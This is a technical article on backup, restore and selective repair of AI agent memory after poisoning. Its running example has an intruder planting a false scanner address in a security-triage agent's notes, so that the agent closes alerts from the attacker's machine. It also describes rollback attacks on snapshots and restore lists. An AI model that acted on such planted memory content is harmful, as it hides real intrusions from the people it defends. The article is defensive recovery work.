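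Any of these methods is practical for a team this small. With a thousand times as many notes and changes, a year of full copies would take 6.5 TB, while copy-on-write versions would take 44 GB. Replaying a year of changes at 5 milliseconds each would take about ten hours, compared with 37 seconds for the small store. Monthly snapshots would cut the ten hours to less than one.

An event log also lets the team rebuild the state at any moment. If an analyst writes a note at 10:00 and an intruder deletes it at 15:00, no nightly copy contains it, but the team can replay the log up to 14:59. But damage to a log or a shared file affects more saved states. A damaged full copy loses one night's state, whereas a damaged shared file makes every version that uses it incomplete, and a missing event prevents the team from rebuilding later states until the next snapshot.

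### How three databases do it

LanceDB, a vector database, creates a new version of a table whenever someone adds, updates or deletes data. Restoring an old version also creates a new version, without duplicating the data. If an intruder alters a scanner note in version 3 and the team restores version 2, the result is version 4, and investigators can still read version 3. If the text and vectors are in the same table, a restore brings back both.

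Elasticsearch, a search engine, stores an index in files called segments, which never change once written. According to Elastic's *Snapshot and restore*, a snapshot copies only the segments that are not yet in the backup repository. Elastic's *how do incremental snapshots work* gives an example:

1. The first snapshot copies segments A and B.
2. New documents create segment C, and the second snapshot copies only C.
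3. Elasticsearch merges A, B and C into a new segment, D, and the third snapshot copies D.
4. An administrator deletes the first snapshot. Nothing leaves the repository, because the second snapshot still uses A and B.
5. The administrator deletes the second snapshot, and Elasticsearch removes A, B and C.

After step 5, only the merged data in D remains. If an intruder had altered a note before the third snapshot, the original text would now be gone.

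PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, uses an event log. An administrator can set it to copy each finished file of its crash-recovery log to an archive before recycling the file. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to load a full backup and replay the archived log up to a chosen time. After recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline" with its own file names, so the new log does not overwrite the old one and a team that chose the wrong time can try again.

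This method restores every database on the server at once. A team that wants only its notes back would have to restore to a spare server and copy them from there.

Changes to a quiet store can also be slow to reach the archive. PostgreSQL archives a log file only when it is full, normally at 16 MB, and 20 changes a day could take a long time to fill one. An administrator can set a time limit, and the PostgreSQL documentation describes a minute or so as reasonable, but a file archived early is still 16 MB long. If each of the 20 changes ended up in its own file, the archive would grow by 320 MB a day before compression.

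### Clean-up jobs that destroy old versions

Old versions take up space, so many systems delete them on a schedule. But an intruder might alter the scanner note on 10 March without the team noticing until 20 March.

In LanceDB, the optimize() function can remove versions older than seven days by default, so the last good version may be gone. The lower-level clean-up function in LanceDB's Lance file format defaults to two weeks and would have kept it. The team can protect a version by tagging it, for example as "march-baseline", but the protection ends if somebody deletes the tag.

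The record of a change can also outlast the earlier data. Databricks' *Work with table history* explains that its tables keep a list of operations, users and times for 30 days by default. But Databricks advises customers to rely on reading old versions only from the past seven days, unless they have raised two separate retention settings. On 20 March, the team might be able to see which account wrote to the table on 10 March but not what the table contained before.

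PostgreSQL leaves the archive to the administrator, who can delete log files from before the oldest backup worth keeping. If the administrator deletes a later file by mistake, replay cannot continue past the missing file.

An intruder who can run these jobs or shorten the retention period can destroy the good version without changing any notes. The team should therefore treat a change to a retention setting as suspicious, and keep versions longer than it expects an intrusion to go unnoticed.

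### Keeping everything from the same moment

An agent's decision can depend on the notes' text and vectors, the agent's memories, the monitoring tool's suppression rules and the embedding model. A consistent cut is a set of copies of these that all reflect the same moment.

If a backup doesn't capture all the data at the same moment, restoring it can create a new security gap. Suppose a backup program copies the notes at 2:00 and the suppression rules at 2:10. At 2:05, an analyst moves the scanner exemption from 10.2.0.14 to 10.2.0.20 in both places. After a restore, the notes exempt the old address and the rules exempt the new one. The team's systems now ignore port scans from both, even though the team had only ever exempted one machine at a time.

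*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring an agent's working environment, warns that states captured separately can together describe an environment that never existed. Even a single backup can have this problem. An Elasticsearch snapshot captures each part of the data at some point between the snapshot's start and end times.

A team with a transparency log can define the cut by the log's size instead of by time. A snapshot for size 8 would contain the text, vectors, memories and rules as they stood after the eighth logged change, which requires the team to log changes to all four. If the store gets only 20 changes a day, the team can pause writes while it makes the copies. If the store is busier, the team can keep writing and then replay the log to bring every copy up to the size the log had when the last copy finished.

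In some memory systems, the data stores can stop matching each other between snapshots. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) describes a system that saves a memory to its vector database before adding it to a graph of related facts. If the graph update fails, the system logs the failure and keeps the memory, so a snapshot taken then would have the memory in the database but not in the graph.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a way to track such failures. For each new memory, the system records three pending updates, to its keyword index, its time-based store and its vectors. It then writes a hashed completion record. If any update fails, the record lists the memory as "degraded", and the system never silently changes that to "complete". A backup program could wait until no memory was pending or degraded. However, some older ways of writing to the system bypass these records.

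The embedding model has to match too, because comparing a query vector from one model with stored vectors from another gives meaningless scores. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested signed packages of documents and their index on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. One package had a valid signature and correct hashes but was built for a different embedding model. A verifier that checked only the signature and hashes accepted it, while one that also compared the model names rejected it.

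### A restore that misses the index

A team that restores only the text can leave the attacker's note in use:

1. On 1 March, the text table and the vector index both contain the address 10.2.0.14. The index keeps its own copy of each note's text so that it can return results quickly.
2. On 10 March, an intruder changes the address in the table to 10.2.0.41. A synchronisation job copies the new text and its vector to the index.
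3. The agent closes an alert from 10.2.0.41 and caches its reasoning for similar alerts.
4. On 12 March, the team restores the table to its state on 9 March. The note in the table matches its original hash again.
5. The synchronisation job looks for rows modified since its last run. The restored row has its old date, 1 March, so the job skips it.
6. Another alert arrives from 10.2.0.41. The search returns the index's copy of the note, and the agent closes the alert.

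An auditor who looked only at the table would conclude that the restore had worked. A program that checks each note's hash at read time would reject the copy from the index. But it would miss the cached reasoning if the agent reads the cache without going through the program. It would also accept a memory where the agent had written that 10.2.0.41 is an approved scanner, because that memory has its own valid log entry.

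*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with deletions, which can leave traces in summaries, indexes and copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, argues that a rollback should cover all of these, as well as caches and files shared between agents. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad entry, then republishes only what passes validation. The method needs a record of what each entry was derived from, and they point out that systems that condense memories into summaries may have destroyed that record.

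The team can avoid most of this by restoring the text, index and memories from one consistent cut and emptying every cache before the agent starts again. If the team has no index that matches the restored text, it has to build a new one.

### Rebuilding the index

Computing the embeddings is most of the work in a rebuild. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 28.8 minutes to embed 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi, or about 1.8 seconds per passage. At that rate, 5,000 notes would take two and a half hours. In their other study, the same embedding model processed 5,000 documents on a Mac laptop in about 15 minutes.

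Loading a saved index is much faster. On the same Raspberry Pi, verifying the signature and hashes of the finished package took 4.4 milliseconds, and loading it together with the embedding model took 2.7 seconds. A team that saves the index with each snapshot can therefore restore in seconds if the saved index is clean.

A team can also rebuild only part of the index. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) describes a store that hashes each chunk of text and computes new embeddings only for chunks whose hashes have changed, which it reports as 10–15% of the content. Going back ten days in the example store would mean re-embedding at most 200 of the 5,000 notes.

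This shortcut is risky after an intrusion. If the intruder replaced a vector but not its text, the text's hash would still match and the store would keep the false vector. The team should instead recompute every embedding or verify the old vectors against a logged commitment.

### History for single memories

Many agent memory systems keep a history for each entry rather than for the whole store. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes this approach in Memory Bank, a hosted store for agents' memories, where each change to a memory creates a revision that nobody can edit. If a language model merged new information into the memory, the revision also records what the model extracted from the source before merging. To undo a change, a team specifies the memory and the revision to restore.

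An intruder with access to Memory Bank has several ways around this history:

- Revisions expire after 365 days by default, but a request that changes a memory can set a shorter period for its own revision.
- Such a request can also turn off the revision altogether. The newest revision would then still contain 10.2.0.14 while the memory itself contained 10.2.0.41. An auditor who compared the two would notice, but the history would have no record of the change.
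- After somebody deletes a memory, its revisions remain available for at most 48 hours. If an intruder deletes the scanner note on a Friday evening, the team may have nothing to restore on Monday morning.

Restoring one entry at a time doesn't affect unrelated work, which is useful if the team knows exactly what the intruder changed. But undoing many false memories this way is as laborious as rejecting lessons one by one in Microsoft's triage agent. An application can make this easier by labeling each revision with the source of its information and searching for that label later.

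Going back to an earlier revision helps only if a clean one exists. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, tested recovery from poisoned memories. Detectors that looked for suspicious content performed barely better than doing nothing, while records of each memory's source helped most. But no automatic method could remove a false instruction from an otherwise legitimate memory without destroying the true information in it. If the true information was never stored separately, no earlier revision would contain it without the false instruction.

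A single memory may also occupy several records in the database. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a pointer marks version 3 of a memory as current, but version 3 is missing. Undoing the change to only one record can leave this kind of mixture of old and new data. The paper's system therefore saves a map of every memory's current version before each update, and restores the whole map if something goes wrong.

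In tests that damaged several records at once, this brought back the complete earlier map without information about which records the fault had changed. Undoing a single record left mixed states. The tests used memories from two conversation benchmarks, LongMemEval-S and LoCoMo. The system relies on another program to detect the damage and needs the saved map to be intact. It would therefore not help against an intruder who can edit the map.

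### Rewinding a session

Some agent frameworks can rewind a conversation, which is different from restoring the agent's memory. *Rewind sessions for agents* describes this feature in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents. If a user makes requests A, B and C, then rewinds to before B, ADK undoes the session changes from B and C. Both requests stay in the log for auditors, but the model no longer receives them.

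The rewind does not change outside systems or data that belongs to the user or the whole application. Suppose request B led the agent to save the false exemption for 10.2.0.41 in a memory shared by all its sessions. After the rewind, the exemption is gone from the conversation, but the agent can still retrieve it from that memory in the next session. According to ADK's documentation, the rewind is also not atomic, so developers should not rewind an active session.

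The Planarian system covers more of this state. It saves the agent's local files and running programs, copying only what has changed. For a remote database, it saves the original values of each row the agent changes, and a rollback writes those values back. In tests on system and database administration, saving this state added 1–3% to the time the agent needed. Planarian covers only changes that pass through it, so it could not undo an edit an intruder made directly in the database.

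### ChronoMem

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, describe a system that saves the agent's entire long-term memory every time it writes something. It works with ADK and stores its data in SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file. For each write, the system does the following in a single transaction:

1. It adds the change to an event log.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of what changed.
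3. It moves a pointer, called HEAD, to the new version.

To restore an earlier version, ChronoMem loads the snapshot and moves HEAD back to it. This avoids replaying the log but uses more storage. In the example store, saving 10 MB of text 20 times a day would use about 73 GB a year without compression. The paper does not report storage or restore times.

When ChronoMem restores a version, it deletes the later ones. It then updates the search index outside the transaction, on a best-effort basis. If that update fails, the memory is back in its earlier state but the index still reflects the later one, as in the scanner example. A team using ChronoMem would need to keep the agent offline until someone had checked the index.

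### How agents behave after a restore

Su and colleagues tested whether an agent that had already seen later information could behave as if it had not. They gave the agent a complete series of conversations from LoCoMo, asked it in ordinary language to return to an earlier point, and then asked questions about the situation at that point. They compared ChronoMem with three methods that do not restore anything:

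- The prompt-only method tells the model to answer as if it had gone back, but leaves the memory unchanged.
- The full-history method also puts every conversation in the prompt, including the later ones.
- Retrieval alone searches the memories for relevant passages and gives them to the model.

The scores are F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

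| Model | ChronoMem | Retrieval alone | Full history | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.1% | 28.9% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5% | 27.1% | 20.6% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.3% | 19.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

ChronoMem also did best on a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.8% of questions correctly with it and 35.5% with retrieval alone. On LoCoMo, its summaries of earlier events were slightly closer to the reference summaries, scoring 0.25 against 0.21.

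These results support restoring the memory rather than telling the model to ignore part of it. But the 2.3% probably exaggerates how badly instructions work. The full-history prompt contained all the later information and still scored much higher, so the prompt-only agent may have lacked the facts it needed. All three models are also small and old, and current models would probably follow such an instruction better.

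ChronoMem's scores are also low, partly because the system often chose the wrong version. The models may also have struggled with the questions themselves. Su and colleagues did not test an agent that had never seen the later conversations, which would have shown the best score a perfect restore could achieve. The benchmarks contain no security alerts, so they do not measure how often a triage agent would still trust 10.2.0.41 after a restore.

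### What makes a snapshot trustworthy

An intruder who can alter snapshots can plant a false note that the team later restores. The team can prevent this by extending the vector index's logged manifest to cover the whole snapshot, including hashes of the memories and suppression rules, and checking the snapshot against that manifest before restoring it.

After the restore, the team should compare the store with the manifest again, even if they see a success message. Elastic warns that if another program modifies a snapshot repository, a restore may appear to succeed even though some data is missing.

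The snapshots also need different credentials from the live store. ChronoMem keeps its event log, snapshots and HEAD pointer in the same SQLite database, so anyone who can write to that file can change both the memory and its history. It is safer to use a backup account that can add snapshots but cannot change or delete them, and a retention lock can enforce this. PostgreSQL's documentation advises administrators to prevent existing log files in the archive from being overwritten. It also recommends restricting who can read the archive, since it contains practically everything in the database.

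Finally, the team has to practise the restore. In the last step of PostgreSQL's procedure, administrators inspect the data before letting ordinary users back in. For a triage agent, the team could restore a snapshot from early March on an isolated machine and send the agent two test alerts. The agent should close the alert for a port scan from 10.2.0.14 and leave the one from 10.2.0.41 open.

Rehearsing a restore before an attack can also reveal gaps in the backups and problems with software versions. PostgreSQL's log does not contain changes to its configuration files, and Elasticsearch snapshots omit security configuration files, so the team has to back these up separately. Elasticsearch 9.2.4 can restore a snapshot from version 8.1.0, but Kibana, the interface that analysts use with it, may then fail to start. Elastic's solution is to restore the snapshot to an intermediate version first.

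## Choosing a clean state and what restoring it loses

A snapshot can pass every integrity check and still contain an attacker's false note. Suppose an intruder using an analyst's stolen account edits the note that gives the scanner's address, changing the address to 10.2.0.41 on the afternoon of 10 March. At 2:00 the next morning, the backup program copies the store, including the false note, logs the snapshot's hash and puts the snapshot in write-once storage. The hash will still match months later because the snapshot holds exactly what the store held that night, but restoring it would bring back the false note.

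The team therefore needs a snapshot from before the first bad write, and has to have kept it long enough.

### How long to keep snapshots

Suppose the team takes a snapshot every S days, keeps each one for R days, and finds the poisoned entry D days after the intruder wrote it. The last clean snapshot dates from some time in the S days before the write. When the team finds the entry, that snapshot is at least D and at most D + S days old. A clean snapshot is therefore guaranteed only if

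R ≥ D + S

If R is less than D, the team has no clean snapshot. If R is between D and D + S, whether it has one depends on how soon before the bad write the last snapshot ran.

For example, a team takes nightly snapshots (S = 1), keeps them for 30 days (R = 30), and discovers the false note on 20 April, 41 days after the edit (D = 41). Its oldest snapshot is from 21 March, 11 days after the edit, so all of its snapshots contain 10.2.0.41. To have a clean one, the team would have needed to keep snapshots for 42 days.

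The formula assumes that every backup ran. If the job failed on the night before the edit, the gap between snapshots was two days, and S should be 2. It also assumes that nobody deleted the snapshots early. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the investigations that Google's Mandiant carried out in 2025, reports that ransomware groups now attack backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage. The report recommends keeping backups in immutable storage and separate from the company's main login system.

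### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms publish figures for dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026) gives a median of three days for Sophos, another security firm, and attributes the decline in dwell time partly to faster responses by defenders. The two firms have different customers, so their figures are not directly comparable. The table shows how long a team would have to keep nightly snapshots in each case.

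| Intrusions | Time undetected | Retention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, median | 3 days | 4 days |
| Mandiant, median | 14 days | 15 days |
| Mandiant, median for espionage | 122 days | 123 days |
| Mandiant, cases with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Nearly 400 days | About 400 days |

A team that planned for the median would have no guarantee in the half of cases that last longer. Mandiant's median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at companies under false identities and may have legitimate access to the notes. Davison (2026) reports in *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses* that malicious activity had gone on for more than three months in 31% of the incidents that Kaspersky's compromise assessment team analysed. Such assessments look for intrusions that an organisation has missed, so they probably find a higher share of long ones.

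These figures measure dwell time, which ends when somebody detects the intruder. A poisoned memory could go unnoticed for much longer, because the false note stays in the store until somebody finds it. A team could discover the stolen account on day 14, reset the password, remove the intruder's malware and consider the incident closed while the note is still there. The note runs no program that security software could detect, and it has no effect until a matching alert arrives. That alert then disappears from the queue, and few people would investigate a missing alert.

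A small team can plan for the worst case in the table, because 400 nightly full copies of the example store, at 17.7 MB each, would take up about 7 GB. A team with a much larger store could keep nightly snapshots for 30 days and monthly ones for 400 days. S would then be about 31 for edits more than 30 days old, so the last clean snapshot before a 41-day-old edit could be 72 days old.

If the log holds the full text of every entry, a team can rebuild the store from it and leave out the false note, even if every snapshot is poisoned.

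### Dating the first bad write

To choose a snapshot, the team has to know when the poisoning began. If the intruder wrote the false note through the normal interface, the transparency log contains a leaf for it. If that leaf is number 5,210, counting from 0, the last state without the note is the log at size 5,210, and the team needs the newest snapshot at or below that size.

Ordinary logs may not go back that far. Kutscher warns that companies that keep logs for a standard 90 days cannot see how a year-long intrusion began. An append-only log has no such limit, as long as the team keeps the log itself.

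If the intruder edited the database directly, the log has no leaf for the change, but the team can hash the scanner note in each saved snapshot and compare it with the hash in the log. If the snapshot of 10 March matches and the snapshot of 11 March does not, the edit happened between them. For a large store, the team could test the middle snapshot and keep halving the range, which would take about six comparisons for 42 snapshots. This shortcut can miss the first edit if the intruder altered the note, changed it back and altered it again later, so a team with a small store should check every snapshot.

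The date of the earliest known bad entry is only a minimum for how far back the team has to go. Suppose the same intruder also wrote a note on 24 February saying that scans from any address between 10.2.0.32 and 10.2.0.63 are routine during maintenance, and nobody has noticed it. That range includes the attacker's machine, 10.2.0.41. If the team restores the snapshot of 10 March, the scanner note will be correct again, but the agent may still close alerts from that machine.

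Several searches can point to an earlier date. The team can use the log to list everything the stolen account wrote, and search the store for other entries about the attacker's machine, including entries for a range that contains it. The team can also compare every exemption in the chosen snapshot with an asset inventory from the same date. Sign-in records may show when the intruder first used the account, although an intruder with several accounts may have written entries under another name.

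To be safer, the team could go back to the first sign of the intruder rather than the first known bad entry. The more good material this would lose, the less attractive it is.

### What going back discards

The loss is the number of good entries per day multiplied by the number of days the team goes back. The example team changes only 20 notes a day, but an agent that saves its own memories could easily bring the total to 200. Going back 41 days would then discard

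200 × 41 = 8,200

good entries in order to remove one false note. Going back 122 days would discard 24,400. If the team had to use a monthly snapshot that was 72 days old, it would lose up to 14,400.

These entries may include warnings about other attacks, and also include withdrawals of earlier entries. If the team moved the scanner to 10.2.0.20 on 20 March and withdrew the exemption for its old address, restoring the 10 March snapshot would exempt that address again.

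A team with a log can avoid most of the loss by restoring a clean snapshot and then replaying the later entries without the bad ones:

1. Load the snapshot on an isolated machine.
2. List every log entry after the snapshot.
3. Set aside the known bad entries, along with anything else the stolen account wrote.
4. Apply the remaining entries in their original order.
5. Review the entries from step 3 and add back the good ones.
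6. Build or verify the index before reconnecting the agent.

Some entries from honest writers will contain the attacker's data. Suppose the false address is in version 3 of the scanner note. On 15 March, another analyst adds an expiry date and saves the whole note as version 4, without noticing the address. If the team skips version 3 but replays version 4, it puts 10.2.0.41 back. The team can catch this by checking the predecessor field in the log, which links version 4 to the rejected version 3. A person can then keep the expiry date and correct the address.

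### Memories the agent derived from the poison

The agent's own memories are harder to sort. On 12 March, it might have closed an alert from 10.2.0.41 and saved the memory "10.2.0.41 is an approved scanner, so its scans need no investigation." This memory has a valid log entry and did not come from the stolen account, so replay will restore it unless the system recorded which entries the agent had read when it wrote the memory, as MemLineage does.

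Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark. When a later session retrieves the attacker's instruction, they record whether it came from the original poisoned entries (persistence), from other entries that now carry it (propagation), or from both. Deleting the original entries fixes only persistence. *MemSecBench* (2026), which tracks poisoning from the first write to the repair, counts a repair as failed if the poison survives or if good memories are lost along with it.

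Without records of each memory's inputs, the team could leave out everything the agent wrote after 10 March. That would be safe against this note but would discard most of the work the replay was meant to save. Searching the memories for "10.2.0.41" would find the obvious copies but miss a memory such as "the new scanner in the server room needs no investigation."

### Choosing a version by describing it

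People do not always know the date or version number they want. ChronoMem accepts a request in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about" some topic, and chooses a version itself. It searches the descriptions saved with the versions twice, once by keyword and once by similarity of meaning. It then combines the two rankings:

score(v) = 1/(k + keyword rank of v) + 1/(k + meaning rank of v)

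where v is a version and k is a constant, commonly 60. A second model reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the one at the top.

On the LoCoMo conversations, it chose the right version in 20.5% of cases, and the right version was among its top five candidates in 38.9%. Keyword search alone chose correctly in 9.3% of cases, and the combined ranking without the second model did so in 12.0%. For MemoryAgentBench, Su and colleagues report 33.4% in the results table but 39.4% in the text, and do not explain the difference.

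Some of the wrong choices were close. On LoCoMo, 31.2% of the chosen versions were within two steps of the right one, counting exact matches. But after a poisoning, even one step can matter, because a version that is one write too late contains the false note and one that is too early loses good entries. Since a restore in ChronoMem deletes the later versions, a team should make a separate copy before restoring.

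The test was deliberately hard, because the requests could not contain dates, session numbers or version numbers. A security team with a log would have the version number, and ChronoMem can restore a version by its identifier without searching. Plain-language requests might still help produce a list of candidate versions for an analyst to compare with the log.

### Repairing only what the poison touched

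Selective repair keeps the current store and changes only the bad entries and whatever depends on them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) starts from a task that went wrong and a list of the memories that caused it. The system follows recorded links from those memories to the agent's conclusions, tool calls and later memories. It keeps anything with an independent source, disables the rest, and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer.

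The test used GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support. "Came back" in the table is the share of repaired cases that failed again when the agent repeated the last request with the repaired memory.

| Method | Repaired | Came back | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Selective repair, repeating nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |
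| A language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Empty the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |

Selective repair produced the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of its repairs did not last. The worst cases were outdated records that should have been replaced or deleted, where 78.1% of repaired failures came back. A triage agent has not recovered if it fails again on later alerts, so a security team would probably accept the extra model calls for the 7.1% rate.

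The study provides little evidence about derived memories, although the method was designed to handle them. Of the 143 derived memories that might have needed attention, the system classified 141 as independently supported and disabled none of them. Wang and colleagues also did not compare their method with restoring a clean snapshot, which is much less crude than emptying the memory because it would keep everything from before the poisoning. In every case, somebody had already identified the faulty memories, which may be the hardest part of a real investigation.

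The rule for independent support is also lenient, because a single unaffected source is enough to keep a conclusion. Suppose the agent concluded that it could close an alert because 10.2.0.41 is the approved scanner and the scan ran during approved hours. The second reason remains true after the team removes the false note, so the rule would keep the conclusion even though the conclusion depends on both reasons.

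Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, published in November, and ask how many derived memories need repair. They simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and saved conclusions based on them. They corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. Afterwards, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong. For example, a conclusion that requires either A or B survives the loss of A if B is still true.

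A language model then recorded only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these records reached about half of all downstream conclusions but 95–100% of the wrong ones. Random records with the same numbers of correct and incorrect links as the model's reached only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The model's records worked because they almost always included enough inputs to determine the conclusion on their own. As long as those inputs stay the same, changes to the others cannot make the conclusion wrong.

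When Chae and colleagues corrected only the source fact and left the outdated conclusions in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed those conclusions. The gap grew with the delay before correction, because the assistant had more time to draw new conclusions from the error. A team that finds a false note after 41 days should therefore expect more memories derived from it than a team that finds it after two.

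These savings depend on conclusions having more than one source of support. In a second test, where the agent had to look up one fact to find the next, 94–100% of the downstream conclusions changed when an earlier fact did. The scanner case is closer to this test, since the agent had no reason to trust 10.2.0.41 except the note. Recording the support also took far more computation than it saved. One model used about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per simulation to record it, which reduced the tokens needed for repairs by about 2,000 to 2,500. The errors in both tests were ordinary mistakes. Chae and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could write text that misleads the model recording the support.

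For a security team with a few thousand notes, restoring and replaying is the safer starting point. The team can use selective repair for the agent's own memories if the system recorded their inputs. Selective repair becomes more attractive when the store is too busy to stop or no clean snapshot is left.

### How much research covers recovery

Few studies of agent memory address recovery. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 27 expose any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieval. The 27 cover three capabilities: returning stored data to an earlier state, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on an outside system. Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer than the total of 27 suggests.

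The number is approximate. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, both classifiers labelled 11 as covering rollback, and only one of them did so for another 8. The share would still be low if a few papers were misclassified. It could be even lower across the field, because Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects.

The June 2026 survey of 435 works found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The August study by Wang and colleagues measures both in constructed cases outside security.

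### What no restore undoes

Restoring the store does not reopen the alerts that the agent closed because of the false note. With a log like Agent Flight Recorder's, the team can list the affected alerts and investigate them again. Without such a log, the team might have to recheck every alert closed since 10 March, which is 41,000 alerts for an agent that handles a thousand a day. At a minute each, that would take one copy of the agent about four weeks, though several copies could share the work.

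The evidence may be gone by the time an alert is reopened. If the company keeps its network logs for 90 days, an agent cannot properly re-examine an alert from 122 days ago. Reopening an alert also does not undo the theft of data the intruder copied in the meantime.

Actions the agent took outside the store also remain in effect after a restore. The agent may have emailed a customer that a scan was harmless, or removed a firewall block on 10.2.0.41. ChronoMem does not attempt to undo these actions, so the team has to put the block back and send the customer a correction.

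A restore can also repeat an action. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents that resume from a saved state and word their requests slightly differently the second time. The outside service treats the reworded request as new, so it may make the same payment twice. A triage agent could similarly disable an employee's account again after an analyst had unlocked it. To avoid this, the team should replay stored entries rather than whole sessions. If the agent must repeat a session, the system should give it the recorded results of its earlier actions instead of carrying out those actions again.

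## Telling an authorised restore from a rollback attack

In a rollback attack, an attacker replaces current data with old but authentic data. A team that restores an old copy of its store changes the data in the same way. Suppose that on 20 April the team adds an indicator of compromise (a technical sign of an intrusion) to warn that an attacker controls 10.2.0.41. That night, an intruder who controls the storage replaces the notes and their index with the copies from 19 April. Every signature and hash in those copies is genuine, but they don't include the warning.

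The team might want to load the same old copies as an attacker would, for example after a faulty script deleted half the notes on 20 April. To recover, the store must accept old copies, but accepting any authentic one leaves it open to the attack. Because the bytes are the same in a restore and an attack, the agent's software needs other evidence that someone authorised ordered the change.

### Counters that only rise

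State continuity means that a program always resumes from the latest state it saved. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how earlier systems enforce it:

1. The program hashes every object in the store and combines the hashes into one digest, D.
2. It reads the value c of a monotonic counter, which is a hardware counter that nobody can lower.
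3. It computes H(D || c) and signs the result. This signed value is the seal.
4. Every later update raises the counter and produces a new seal.

If the counter was at 57 on 19 April, adding the new warning raises it to 58. The intruder's old copy has a valid seal for 57, but the software rejects it because the counter is now at 58. Changing the number in the seal would make the signature invalid.

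These systems usually run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program's code and memory from whoever operates the machine. *Chimera* (2026) notes that this hardware does not provide state continuity by itself, because someone who controls the operating system can still feed the program old data. Early versions of Intel's SGX had a counter, but Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV do not, so a team using either would need a separate security chip or a counter service.

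Witnesses give similar protection to a counter, but if the agent accepts checkpoints up to a day old, an intruder can hide the new warning for a day. A counter lets the software detect the swap the next time it loads the store, but everyone has to trust one piece of hardware instead of several independent witnesses.

A counter used this way also blocks authorised restores. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), for example, treats any mismatch between the saved value and the counter as an attempted rollback. An administrator who loaded the 19 April copy to undo the faulty script's changes would get the same error as the intruder.

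### How REBOUND records a restore

REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, solves this by copying the old content into a new state with a higher counter value, rather than ever returning to the old one. Every change has to pass through a reference monitor, an isolated program that checks permissions and creates the seals.

Suppose the monitor sealed the genuine scanner note at counter value 40 and an intruder's version, with the address 10.2.0.41, at 49. The counter now stands at 58. To restore the genuine note, the monitor does the following:

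1. It records who asked for the restore, why, and which notes it affects.
2. It checks that the request has the necessary approvals and that the old version is still eligible.
3. It verifies, against the current seal, that the version from 40 existed and had the recorded hash.
4. It adds a new version, numbered 59, with the same content hash and a pointer to version 40 as its origin.
5. It records that the restore is complete.
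6. It seals the new state with the value 59, saves it and raises the counter to 59.

The agent accepts the restored note because its seal matches the counter. An auditor can see from the pointer that version 59 is a restore and read the reason in the log. Old files that an intruder simply copies back still fail the check, because their seal is for version 40.

An attacker might crash the machine partway through, hoping it will later accept a half-finished state prepared for counter value 59. REBOUND therefore raises the counter by two after every crash, here from 58 to 60, so nothing prepared for 59 can become valid. If the storage then offers several possible states to resume from, an administrator has to choose one. Burke and colleagues leave the rules for that choice to future work.

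### An old list of restore points

Before ordering a restore, an administrator looks at a list of available snapshots. If that list is in ordinary storage, an intruder can roll back the list instead of the store.

Suppose the team discovers on 18 April that the snapshot "march-baseline" contains the false scanner note, and removes that snapshot from the list. Two days later, when the administrator needs to restore something, the intruder supplies the 17 April list with its valid old seal and the matching snapshot. The administrator chooses "march-baseline", and the monitor restores the false note with proper authorisation. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack.

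REBOUND prevents it by keeping three append-only Merkle trees, for the versions of each object, the list of restore points and the audit log. It combines their roots into one:

R = H(H<sub>V</sub> || H<sub>S</sub> || H<sub>L</sub>)

Here H<sub>V</sub>, H<sub>S</sub> and H<sub>L</sub> are the roots of the three trees. The monitor seals R with the current counter value and accepts only restore points that it can verify against R. The list from 17 April fails this check because nobody can prove that its outdated entry for "march-baseline" is still valid.

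Removing a bad snapshot from the list, which Burke and colleagues call pruning, must also leave a record. If the team just deleted the entry, the monitor could not distinguish an administrator's removal from an entry wrongly omitted by the storage. REBOUND adds a tombstone that gives the reason and time, then blocks any restore of that snapshot. The team can later delete the snapshot's content to save space, though it would want to keep a poisoned one as evidence.

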